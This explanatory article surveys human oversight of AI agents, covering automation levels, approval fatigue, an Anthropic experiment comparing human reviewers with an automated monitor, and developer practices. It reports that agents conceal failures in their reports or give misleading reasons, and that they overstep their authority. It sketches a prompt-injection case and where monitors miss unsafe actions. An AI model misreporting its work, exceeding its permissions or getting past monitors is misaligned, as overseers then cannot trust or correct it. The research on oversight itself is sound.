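# The human role in supervising autonomous AI agents

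## What it means for a person to move further out of the loop

Human supervision of AI agents means keeping people in charge of software that carries out tasks on its own. Engineers and psychologists have studied people who supervise machines, such as autopilots and chemical plants, for half a century. In the early 2020s, developers began to create AI agents by connecting large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to tools that let them edit code, operate websites and move laboratory instruments. Unlike a chatbot's answer, which has no effect until somebody uses it, an agent's work may have changed a file or spent money before anybody reads its output.

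Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how the overseer's work has grown. With older predictive systems, a person judged one output, such as a risk score. Chatbots added long texts with no single correct answer to check against. Agents add a stream of intermediate steps, which arrive faster than anyone can properly review them. So people check fewer individual steps and more often look at the work as a whole. Many describe this as humans moving further out of the loop, though the phrase covers several different changes.

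### Agents, actions, runs and traces

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." For example, a nightly backup script follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, while an agent works out its steps as it goes.

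Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a checkout page that charges tax twice. The agent searches the code for the tax function, opens two files, runs the tests, edits a line and runs the tests again. A test fails, so the agent makes another edit, runs the tests a third time and submits the change. An action is one step that an agent takes through a tool, so this agent took nine. The run is everything from the developer's instruction to the submitted change. The trace is the record of the run that people can see: the plan, the actions, their results and the agent's stated reasons.

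The trace of a run can differ from what the agent did. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. If the coding agent's trace ends with the message "all tests pass", the raw test output is better evidence, though neither shows whether customers still pay tax twice.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe such a system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment, and U the user or institution that delegates authority. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and permissions and contains the approval prompts. With the same model, one harness could make the coding agent ask before every edit, while another could let it publish directly to the live shop. Feng and colleagues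 conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A designer can require a strong agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when the agent waits for their decision before acting, and on the loop when the agent acts unless they stop it. When the person is out of the loop, the agent acts without any human input. Much of this vocabulary comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In a review of US policy on such weapons, Human Rights Watch (2013) described an on-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can end the engagement. In 2019, an expert group writing ethics guidelines for the European Commission applied the terms to AI in general and added "human-in-command" for the power to decide whether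 and how to use a system.

Some cases are hard to classify in this scheme. In its earlier report *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch counted certain on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was too limited to matter. The same holds for a coding agent that publishes changes overnight, when its supervisor has a stop button but is asleep. Whether someone is on the loop depends on whether they have the time and information to use the button.

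Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use "out of the loop" more broadly. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) applies the term to people who monitor automated systems, and even to those who accept or reject a computer's actions. By that standard, a developer who approves every edit is already out of the loop, because they no longer do the work. Kaber and Endsley were concerned with engagement in the task, whereas the weapons debate was about authority. In discussions of AI agents, the term mostly refers to authority, though a person can have full authority over an agent and know very little about what it is doing.

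"Further out" suggests a single distance, and there are at least three separate questions inside it:

- When does the person act: before the agent does, during the run, or afterwards?
- What does the person judge: one action, a plan, a whole run, or a set of agents?
- What can the person do: veto, edit, stop, or change the rules?

Three people who supervise coding agents can each be out of the loop in a different way. A plan reviewer approves the agent's plan and then sees nothing until the change arrives. A live watcher follows every action on a screen but can only stop the run. A fleet manager never opens a run, but reads weekly figures for forty agents and can change which files all of them may touch. It is hard to say who is furthest out, because the fleet manager sees the work last and in the least detail, yet has more power over next week's runs than the live watcher. Zhu and Cai similarly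 object to ranking agents on a single scale of autonomy. They point out that "more agentic" may mean a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer task or access to a more consequential environment, and that none of these implies the others.

### Levels of automation

The single ladder of automation levels comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and arms. Divers were reaching their physical limits, and fully autonomous robots did not exist. The compromise was supervisory control, in which a computer handles short stretches of work by itself while a person monitors it and occasionally reprograms it or takes over.

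One arm from the same laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could take a nut off a bolt. The operator placed the gripper on the nut, recorded the position and entered a string of commands. The arm then gripped the nut, turned it 180 degrees and pulled. If it met resistance above a set force, the nut was still on, so the arm repeated the turn. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button.

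Watching and stopping an agent are a small part of supervising it. Sheridan's short, undated statement *Automation* divides supervision into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. The coding agent's supervisor chooses the task, writes the instructions and permissions, follows the run, finds out why it went wrong, stops it, and writes better instructions next time.

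The best-known legacy of the 1978 report is a ten-level scale. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, printed, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
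5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The person is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, the computer's authority to act stays the same and only what the person is told changes. The scale also doesn't cover whether the person can undo an action or change the rules for the next one, which matters a good deal when an agent takes dozens of actions in a run.

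Parasuraman and colleagues made the ladder more flexible by splitting a task into four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A coding agent might read any file and trace the tax bug to a line without help, both at a high level of automation, then propose a fix and wait for approval, which is level 5 for the decision. Once the developer agrees, it makes the edit and publishes it unaided, so no single level describes the whole arrangement. They argued for choosing levels carefully because automation changes human work as well as replacing it. The developer who approves this fix, for example, has to judge a diagnosis without having done the search that led to it.

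In a 2020 critique on the STS Roundtable site, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that even the refined scheme treats full automation as the goal, and that one-dimensional levels assume more automation must mean less human control. He notes that Sheridan himself had expressed surprise at how seriously people took the levels. The objection looks right for software. If the coding agent works alone for an hour on a separate copy of the code that the developer can discard with one command, automation and control are both high.

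### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues also divide autonomy into levels, but they name each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, uses these roles to grade autonomy, with stricter governance at each higher level. The roles are easy to confuse with those in an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues (2023), which describe the AI instead of the user. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) shows, the AI is a consultant at level 2 of that scale and a collaborator at level 3. In Feng's scheme, the user takes these two roles in the opposite order.

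To compare the roles on one job, imagine an online shop whose agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month. For each request, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and delivery record, checks the refund policy and the customer's earlier claims, works out an amount, pays it, writes a reply and closes the case. With the smaller steps in between, that comes to about 20 actions a request, or 200,000 a month. If a person spent ten seconds approving each action, which is enough time to read a line on a screen but not to open an order history, the approvals would take about 556 hours a month. That is full-time work for three or four people.

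Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which could make the customer the user here, even though the shop grants the authority to pay. Zhu and Cai distinguish the institution that delegates, the human operator who approves or monitors on its behalf, and the people the actions affect. In their terms, the supervisor is the human operator, and the customers are among those affected.

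As an **operator**, the supervisor works through each request and calls on the agent for help. The agent may fetch an order or suggest an amount, but it carries out nothing until the supervisor accepts it. The supervisor also does the planning, so the 556 hours are a minimum. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for high-stakes work that requires expertise, but most refunds are not high-stakes and don't require expertise.

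As a **collaborator**, the supervisor divides the requests with the agent. The supervisor might keep the 1,000 hardest, such as disputes over damaged goods, and leave the agent the missing parcels. At six minutes each, those 1,000 cases take 100 hours. The supervisor can also edit the agent's plans directly and take over any of its runs. This freedom to step in at any point distinguishes the role from those further out of the loop.

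When the supervisor is a **consultant**, the agent now leads and asks for advice, such as whether a photograph shows damage that the policy covers or how generous to be after a courier strike. The supervisor answers by message and can pause the agent or ask it to redo a step, but may be unable to take over or edit its work. In Feng's account, the user also reviews the agent's plan. Reviewing 10,000 plans would defeat the purpose, so it would make more sense for the shop to have the supervisor comment on one standard plan for each kind of request.

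The agent contacts a supervisor acting as an **approver** only when it cannot continue, lacks a password, or reaches an action that needs sign-off. Say the shop requires approval for refunds above $200, and 500 requests a month exceed that. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes about 17 hours, and the other 9,500 refunds go out before anyone has looked at them. Feng and colleagues think this level fits work with many low-stakes decisions, which describes refunds fairly well. They also warn that users may approve without reading, and that an agent may not reliably recognise consequential actions. The shop's threshold has the second problem, because a thousand fraudulent claims of $30 each would cost $30,000 without triggering one request for approval.

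**Observer.** The supervisor can read the activity logs and shut the agent down completely with an emergency switch, but cannot correct an individual refund while the agent works. In the 17 hours that an approver spends on large payments, an observer could read 100 traces at ten minutes each, or 1 percent of the month's runs. Foster describes this kind of change as a move from issuing commands to allocating attention. Feng and colleagues doubt that agents at this level are worth the risk in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, where actions cannot affect the outside world, and for work that human involvement would demonstrably make worse. A refund agent pays out real money, so the first exception does not apply, and to meet the second, the shop would have to prove that human involvement makes the agent's work worse.

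A shop would probably want a supervisor who watches runs in progress, holds a payment that looks odd, reverses a bad refund the next day and lowers the agent's spending limit after a wave of fraud. None of the five roles covers all of this. Feng's observer can watch the runs through the logs but cannot do the rest, and an approver mainly responds when the agent asks. The five roles describe the involvement that an agent's design requires or allows during a task, but much of supervision is what people do unprompted, and this changes as users gain experience. The shop also does not need to choose one role for everything. It could let the agent look up orders with nobody watching, require approval for large payments, and send suspected fraud to a person from the start.

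## What a person catches when approving each action

Approval is a person's decision to allow or refuse one proposed action or plan before the agent carries it out. When a supervisor approves a $900 refund, the shop's log records only the click. Most people who saw that entry would conclude that the supervisor checked the refund, which assumes that the supervisor read the request, understood what it would do, compared it with the order and the policy, and would have refused a bad one.

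A high approval rate does not show that people review requests carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts, the messages in which the agent asks before it acts. If 97 in 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97 of them, and someone who hardly reads them may approve about as many. An experimenter can tell the two apart by planting a seeded error, a request known to be bad, and seeing who refuses it. The share of real errors that reviewers detect is their catch rate.

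### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic ran such a test through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built only for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no harm.

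Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the dangerous command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated monitor, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the monitor decides. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without a check. Everything else goes to a language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from this model so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower pass reasons about what was flagged. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or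 twenty in a session, the system asks the person to step in.

Anthropic gives two more counts from the experiment. The monitor blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the monitor allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
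| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the monitor let through, so adding people to the monitor raises the total caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' catches were independent of the monitor's, they would have refused about 16. The lower number suggests that the commands the monitor misses are also hard for people to catch.

This sum also assumes that either the monitor or the person can block an action. When the person makes the final decision, much of what a monitor flags can still go through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. In one version, a model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10 to the participant,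 including all 7 that overstepped. Participants approved 46% of the requests to overstep.

The result matters to many users because Anthropic has changed who approves actions by default, and anyone who wants to approve each one must now choose to. When *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the monitor in March 2026, users had to approve every file write and shell command by default. On 14 August, a week after publishing the experiment, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

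### Commands and plans

The same users who approve 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they still read some of what they are asked to approve. One explanation is that plans are easier to judge. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent is going to do, which the user can compare with what they wanted. A command shows how one step works, often in notation that hides its effect.

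*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format. Plans and side-by-side views of file changes are far more informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, 31 of which involved approval prompts that showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

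The 39% is weaker evidence than it looks. Users can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they caught a problem. They may also refuse commands less often because the commands carry out something they have already agreed to. Nobody seeded the plans with errors, so the figures don't show how many dangerous plans users would notice. Even a careful review of the plan would not cover the commands. For example, a user could reasonably approve a plan to delete old test data, and the agent could then delete the wrong folder.

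What people inspect seems to matter more than how careful they are in general. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that chance could explain. The same person may read every line the agent writes but approve the command that sends the code somewhere without checking it closely. However, developers who inspected the changes line by line were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

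### Why people approve bad requests

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people answer so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Some users respond by switching the prompts off.

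The **vigilance decrement**, a decline in detection over a long watch, probably explains part of the pattern called fatigue. Psychologists have studied it since the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version, the Clock Test, in which people watched a pointer for occasional double steps. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% within half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Mackworth also found that a break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect, according to the review *The vigilance decrement* (2025).

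Researchers still disagree about what changes when a person starts to miss more signals. In signal detection theory, the person's sensitivity may fall, or they may raise their criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the impressions that signals and non-signals make on them, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how strong an impression must be before they report a signal. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found a change in the criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in sensitivity.

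A reviewer whose criterion has risen can still see that a command looks odd but has become reluctant to say so, whereas a reviewer whose sensitivity has fallen no longer sees it. A higher criterion reduces false alarms as well as catches, so counting false alarms helps to distinguish the two changes. Anthropic does not report how often its testers refused harmless commands, so its experiment cannot show which change took place.

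The vigilance decrement can explain only part of the result. It fits the drop in the share of dangerous commands caught, from 17% to 5%, although testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest. But testers were already missing about 83% of dangerous commands early in the session, before they had much time to tire.

Rarity is a more likely explanation for those early misses, at least for testers who had used coding agents before and expected harmless prompts. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that people overlook things that seldom appear. Their searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used millions of searches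 to study even rarer items. Players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item and spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, the Association for Psychological Science reported.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* shows that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that there is nothing to find. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which radiologists and airport screeners had the same problem despite their training. The size of the effect may differ for permission prompts, which are lines of text rather than X-ray images, but a reviewer who has seen forty harmless commands has a similar reason to stop looking early.

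In one version of Yan's experiment, which is roughly comparable, participants had to approve or block each action. Seven of the 18 requests overstepped the task, and participants blocked 59.6% of those, more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. The difference in how often such requests appeared probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Yan also described each action in plain language and the session was short. The requests also differed in kind. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few users would mind, while only 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling.

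**Automation bias**, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong, adds to this. Each prompt implicitly recommends approval, because the agent has already selected the command as its next step. If the last forty proposals were fine, it is reasonable to guess that the next one is too. A related problem is complacency, which means checking an automated system too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automation for a person's attention. A developer who is thinking about a bug when the prompt appears has such a competing task.

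Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice or training does not remove them. Knowing about the danger may not help much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

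### Twenty dangerous actions among 200,000

Suppose 20 of the refund agent's 200,000 monthly actions are dangerous, such as paying a refund into a fraudster's account instead of the customer's. If the catch rates from the coding experiment carried over, people approving every action would stop about 3 of the 20, while the monitor would stop about 18.

Using both human approval and the monitor would stop about one more dangerous action every nine months than using the monitor alone. At 556 hours of approvals a month, stopping that one action would take nearly 5,000 hours of work.

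The estimate for people is probably too high. At ten seconds a prompt, an approver reaches the fiftieth in just over eight minutes. Without breaks that restore attention, they would spend almost the whole day past that point, where the testers caught about 5% of dangerous actions. Dangerous actions would also be much rarer than in the experiment, at one in 10,000, or 0.01%. That is well below the 0.15% at which players in the study by Mitroff and Biggs missed most targets.

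The monitor's estimated catch rate may also be too high, because Anthropic tested it on clearly dangerous commands, and a fraudulent refund can look exactly like an honest one. The monitor also sometimes blocks harmless actions. In its earlier post, Anthropic put that rate at 0.4%, measured on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. At that rate, the monitor would block about 800 of the shop's harmless actions each month, along with the 18 dangerous ones. About one in 45 blocked actions would be dangerous, so someone reviewing them would have far more reason to look closely than someone approving every action. At two minutes each, the reviews would take about 27 hours a month.

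### Objections to the experiment

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it was testing its own product and published the result in the article that announced the new default. An outside vendor ran the sessions, which reduces the concern about bias but doesn't remove it. The experiment also tested only whether people catch one kind of error, a clearly dangerous command, and they may do better or worse on others.

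The testers also had no code of their own to lose. A developer who sees a command that would delete the company's customer database may well react faster than someone in a practice environment. Some survey evidence supports this. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 31% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. But higher stakes do not reliably make developers more careful. For six of the seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems told Wu and colleagues that they approved without close review more often than other developers did.

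Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This answers part of the objection about practice environments, since these users had real projects. The data are weaker evidence for comparing reviewers, because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the job. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates of harm in ordinary use.

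The harm from false blocks remains the least documented part of the case. In the August article, Anthropic gives no false-block rate alongside the 89%. It says that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, but not how many of those blocks were mistaken. The earlier 0.4% figure comes from Anthropic's own staff. In the same post, the company reported that the monitor missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its authority.

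An independent test with harder requests produced much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests, many of them deliberately vague about their target, such as a request to cancel "stale" jobs when some of the matching jobs belonged to other people. Of the actions that changed something, auto mode allowed 81.0% of the unsafe ones and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. The monitor missed some of the unsafe actions because it does not check edits to files inside the project, which made up over a third of all the actions that changed something. Among the actions it does check, it still missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

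Ji and colleagues caution that their numbers are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose cases at the edge of what the user had authorised. They also tested the monitor in April, and Anthropic has strengthened it since. Their test had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether people or the monitor would do better on such cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. People have one clear advantage in judging what they authorised, because they know what they meant. The paid testers could make little use of this advantage, because the project was not theirs.

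The programmer Simon Willison, who writes about AI security, agrees in a post on the announcement that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour (Willison, 2026). He points out that the monitor still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation that it protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, a software package's instructions could tell the agent to fetch some files before running the tests, using a tool that secretly steals data. Willison does not see how any version of auto mode could stop that, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

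Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. Its earlier post conceded that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully approves every action. This advice is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6% unless careful review is a different activity from answering prompts, which it may well be. An engineer who spends half an hour on one database change, knows what the change should do and suspects it might be wrong is in a very different position from a tester answering a fiftieth prompt. The experiment did not measure what such an engineer would catch.

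## What people do when they supervise whole runs

Few people can spend half an hour on every change an agent makes, so most of its actions have to go ahead without approval. Instead, people supervise the agent by setting limits, watching runs, reviewing results and stepping in.

Because the agent no longer waits for an answer, supervision can look like neglect. Suppose two developers each give a coding agent an evening's work and go out to dinner. One has confined the agent to a copy of the code, and tries out the new checkout page in the morning before releasing it. The other has given the agent access to the live shop and reads only its closing message. The first developer is still supervising during dinner, because they would probably discover a bad run in time to discard it, whereas the second would treat it the same as a good one.

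In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers. They distinguish Monitor, when the developer follows the agent's work, from Wait, when the developer does something else while the agent works, such as planning another task or watching YouTube. A developer who waits can still be supervising if the limits set beforehand or the review afterwards can deal with a bad result.

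### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code when it still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted, so one run can contain several turns.

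Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent proceed and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most turns leave little time for monitoring. But the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The success rate matters because fewer interventions alone could mean either a better agent or a less attentive user.

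The researchers also had Claude classify 998,481 individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. A person appeared to be involved in 67% of actions on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, but Claude also could not see any review that customers did later in their own systems.

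Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. The share of runs with an irreversible action could be much higher. If these actions were spread evenly, about 15% of runs with 20 actions would include at least one. They probably cluster in certain jobs, which would lower that share overall but raise it for an agent whose job is to send emails.

### What an interruption rate leaves out

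The rise in interruptions may simply reflect the switch to automatic approval. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it. With automatic approval, the only way to stop the agent is to interrupt it, so interruptions could rise even if people paid less attention than before. Anthropic itself notes that its default settings steered new users towards approving each action, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input.

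Experienced users may also give the agent more to do in each turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that one user message set off about 5 actions when the user seemed new to the task and 12 when the user seemed expert. If turns grew by the same proportion as people gained experience with Claude Code, a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would be a drop from one per 100 actions to one per 133.

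The users who reached 750 sessions are also unusual. The February study's figures on experience cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before publication had averaged about five a day. They may have worked differently from the start. The two averages also don't show that automatic approval and frequent interruptions occurred in the same sessions.

Even if all these explanations were wrong, the interruption rate would not show how many bad turns went uninterrupted. Imagine two supervisors who each oversee 1,000 turns, of which 100 go wrong:

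| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad turns interrupted | 70 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Good turns interrupted | 20 of 900 | 81 of 900 |
| Share of all turns interrupted | 9% | 9% |

Supervisor A catches most of the bad turns. Supervisor B interrupts good and bad turns equally often, which is no better than choosing at random. People also interrupt for reasons other than mistakes. When Anthropic classified 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

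Independent data show that similar rates of objection don't guarantee that users catch problems at similar rates. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code interrupted 4.5% of turns, a rate that stayed stable over time, and objected about ten times as often after the agent had finished. They objected at similar rates whether the agent wrote nearly all of the code or shared the writing with them. Yet the code that agents wrote almost alone introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for shared code. An automated scanner counted the flaws, and the projects may have differed in other ways.

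*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier release of SWE-chat. In 91% of the failures whose resolution appeared in the logs, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. The researchers counted a failure only if the developer had objected to it, so the data leave out failures that everybody missed and are not good evidence that developers are watchful.

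Researchers would need a random sample of runs, including those that nobody interrupted, to tell supervision from neglect. Independent reviewers would grade each run for errors, and the researchers would check which errors the supervisor had stopped or corrected before they did harm. This would give a catch rate for supervision, as the approval experiment did for prompts. Researchers could estimate that rate with less effort by seeding runs with errors. They would also need to record what limits the supervisor had set and which results they had opened, since a run without interruptions may not have needed any.

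### Four kinds of supervisory work

Counting interruptions also leaves out much of what supervisors do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 13 of whom had at least seven years of programming experience. It describes four kinds of work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. The researchers caution that this order partly reflects their questions, which asked what developers did before, during and after a run.

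Setting limits on an agent starts before the developer describes a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another constantly improved a file of standing instructions about the project. Others left the default settings alone, and one could not choose the model because another team had set up the agent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% of developers said they restricted what their agents could access. How much autonomy they gave an agent depended more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained 2.1%.

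Planning with the agent means agreeing on an approach before it starts. The developers revised plans with their agents, divided large jobs into small pieces and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves. They found it hard to know how much detail to give. One imagined asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent might write a program that always stops at T, when the developer wanted to be able to set the length of the stop. People do keep control of this part of the work. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic estimated that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

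Live monitoring was rare. Most of the 17 developers never set out to read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked at it mostly glanced. Some relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, agents began doing things nobody had asked for. When developers found a problem, correcting the agent midway often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that monitoring was rare because the tasks were simple and finished quickly, which left little to watch.

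A year later, 57% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. This may reflect longer tasks, or people may have counted the occasional glance as watching. About 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, 51% because it changed more than they had asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

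The 17 developers discussed reviewing the agent's code afterwards more than any other part of the work. One approved every line that would join a larger system, while another put no limits on the agent when it built prototypes. Reviewing was slow because the developers had not written the code. One spent a long time working out how to change something as small as a font size. Each time the agent fixed a problem, they had more to review, because the agent might have changed something else too.

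These reviews can also miss actions that don't change the finished code, such as opening a file of passwords. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. An online shop would have the same problem if the person supervising its refund agent read the agent's replies to customers but never checked the payments.

### Where the shortcuts fail

Developers cannot read everything, so they look for quicker ways to judge whether the work is sound. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four such shortcuts and consider them necessary adaptations to the volume of work. The shortcuts are often reasonable, but each depends on an assumption that can fail without visible warning.

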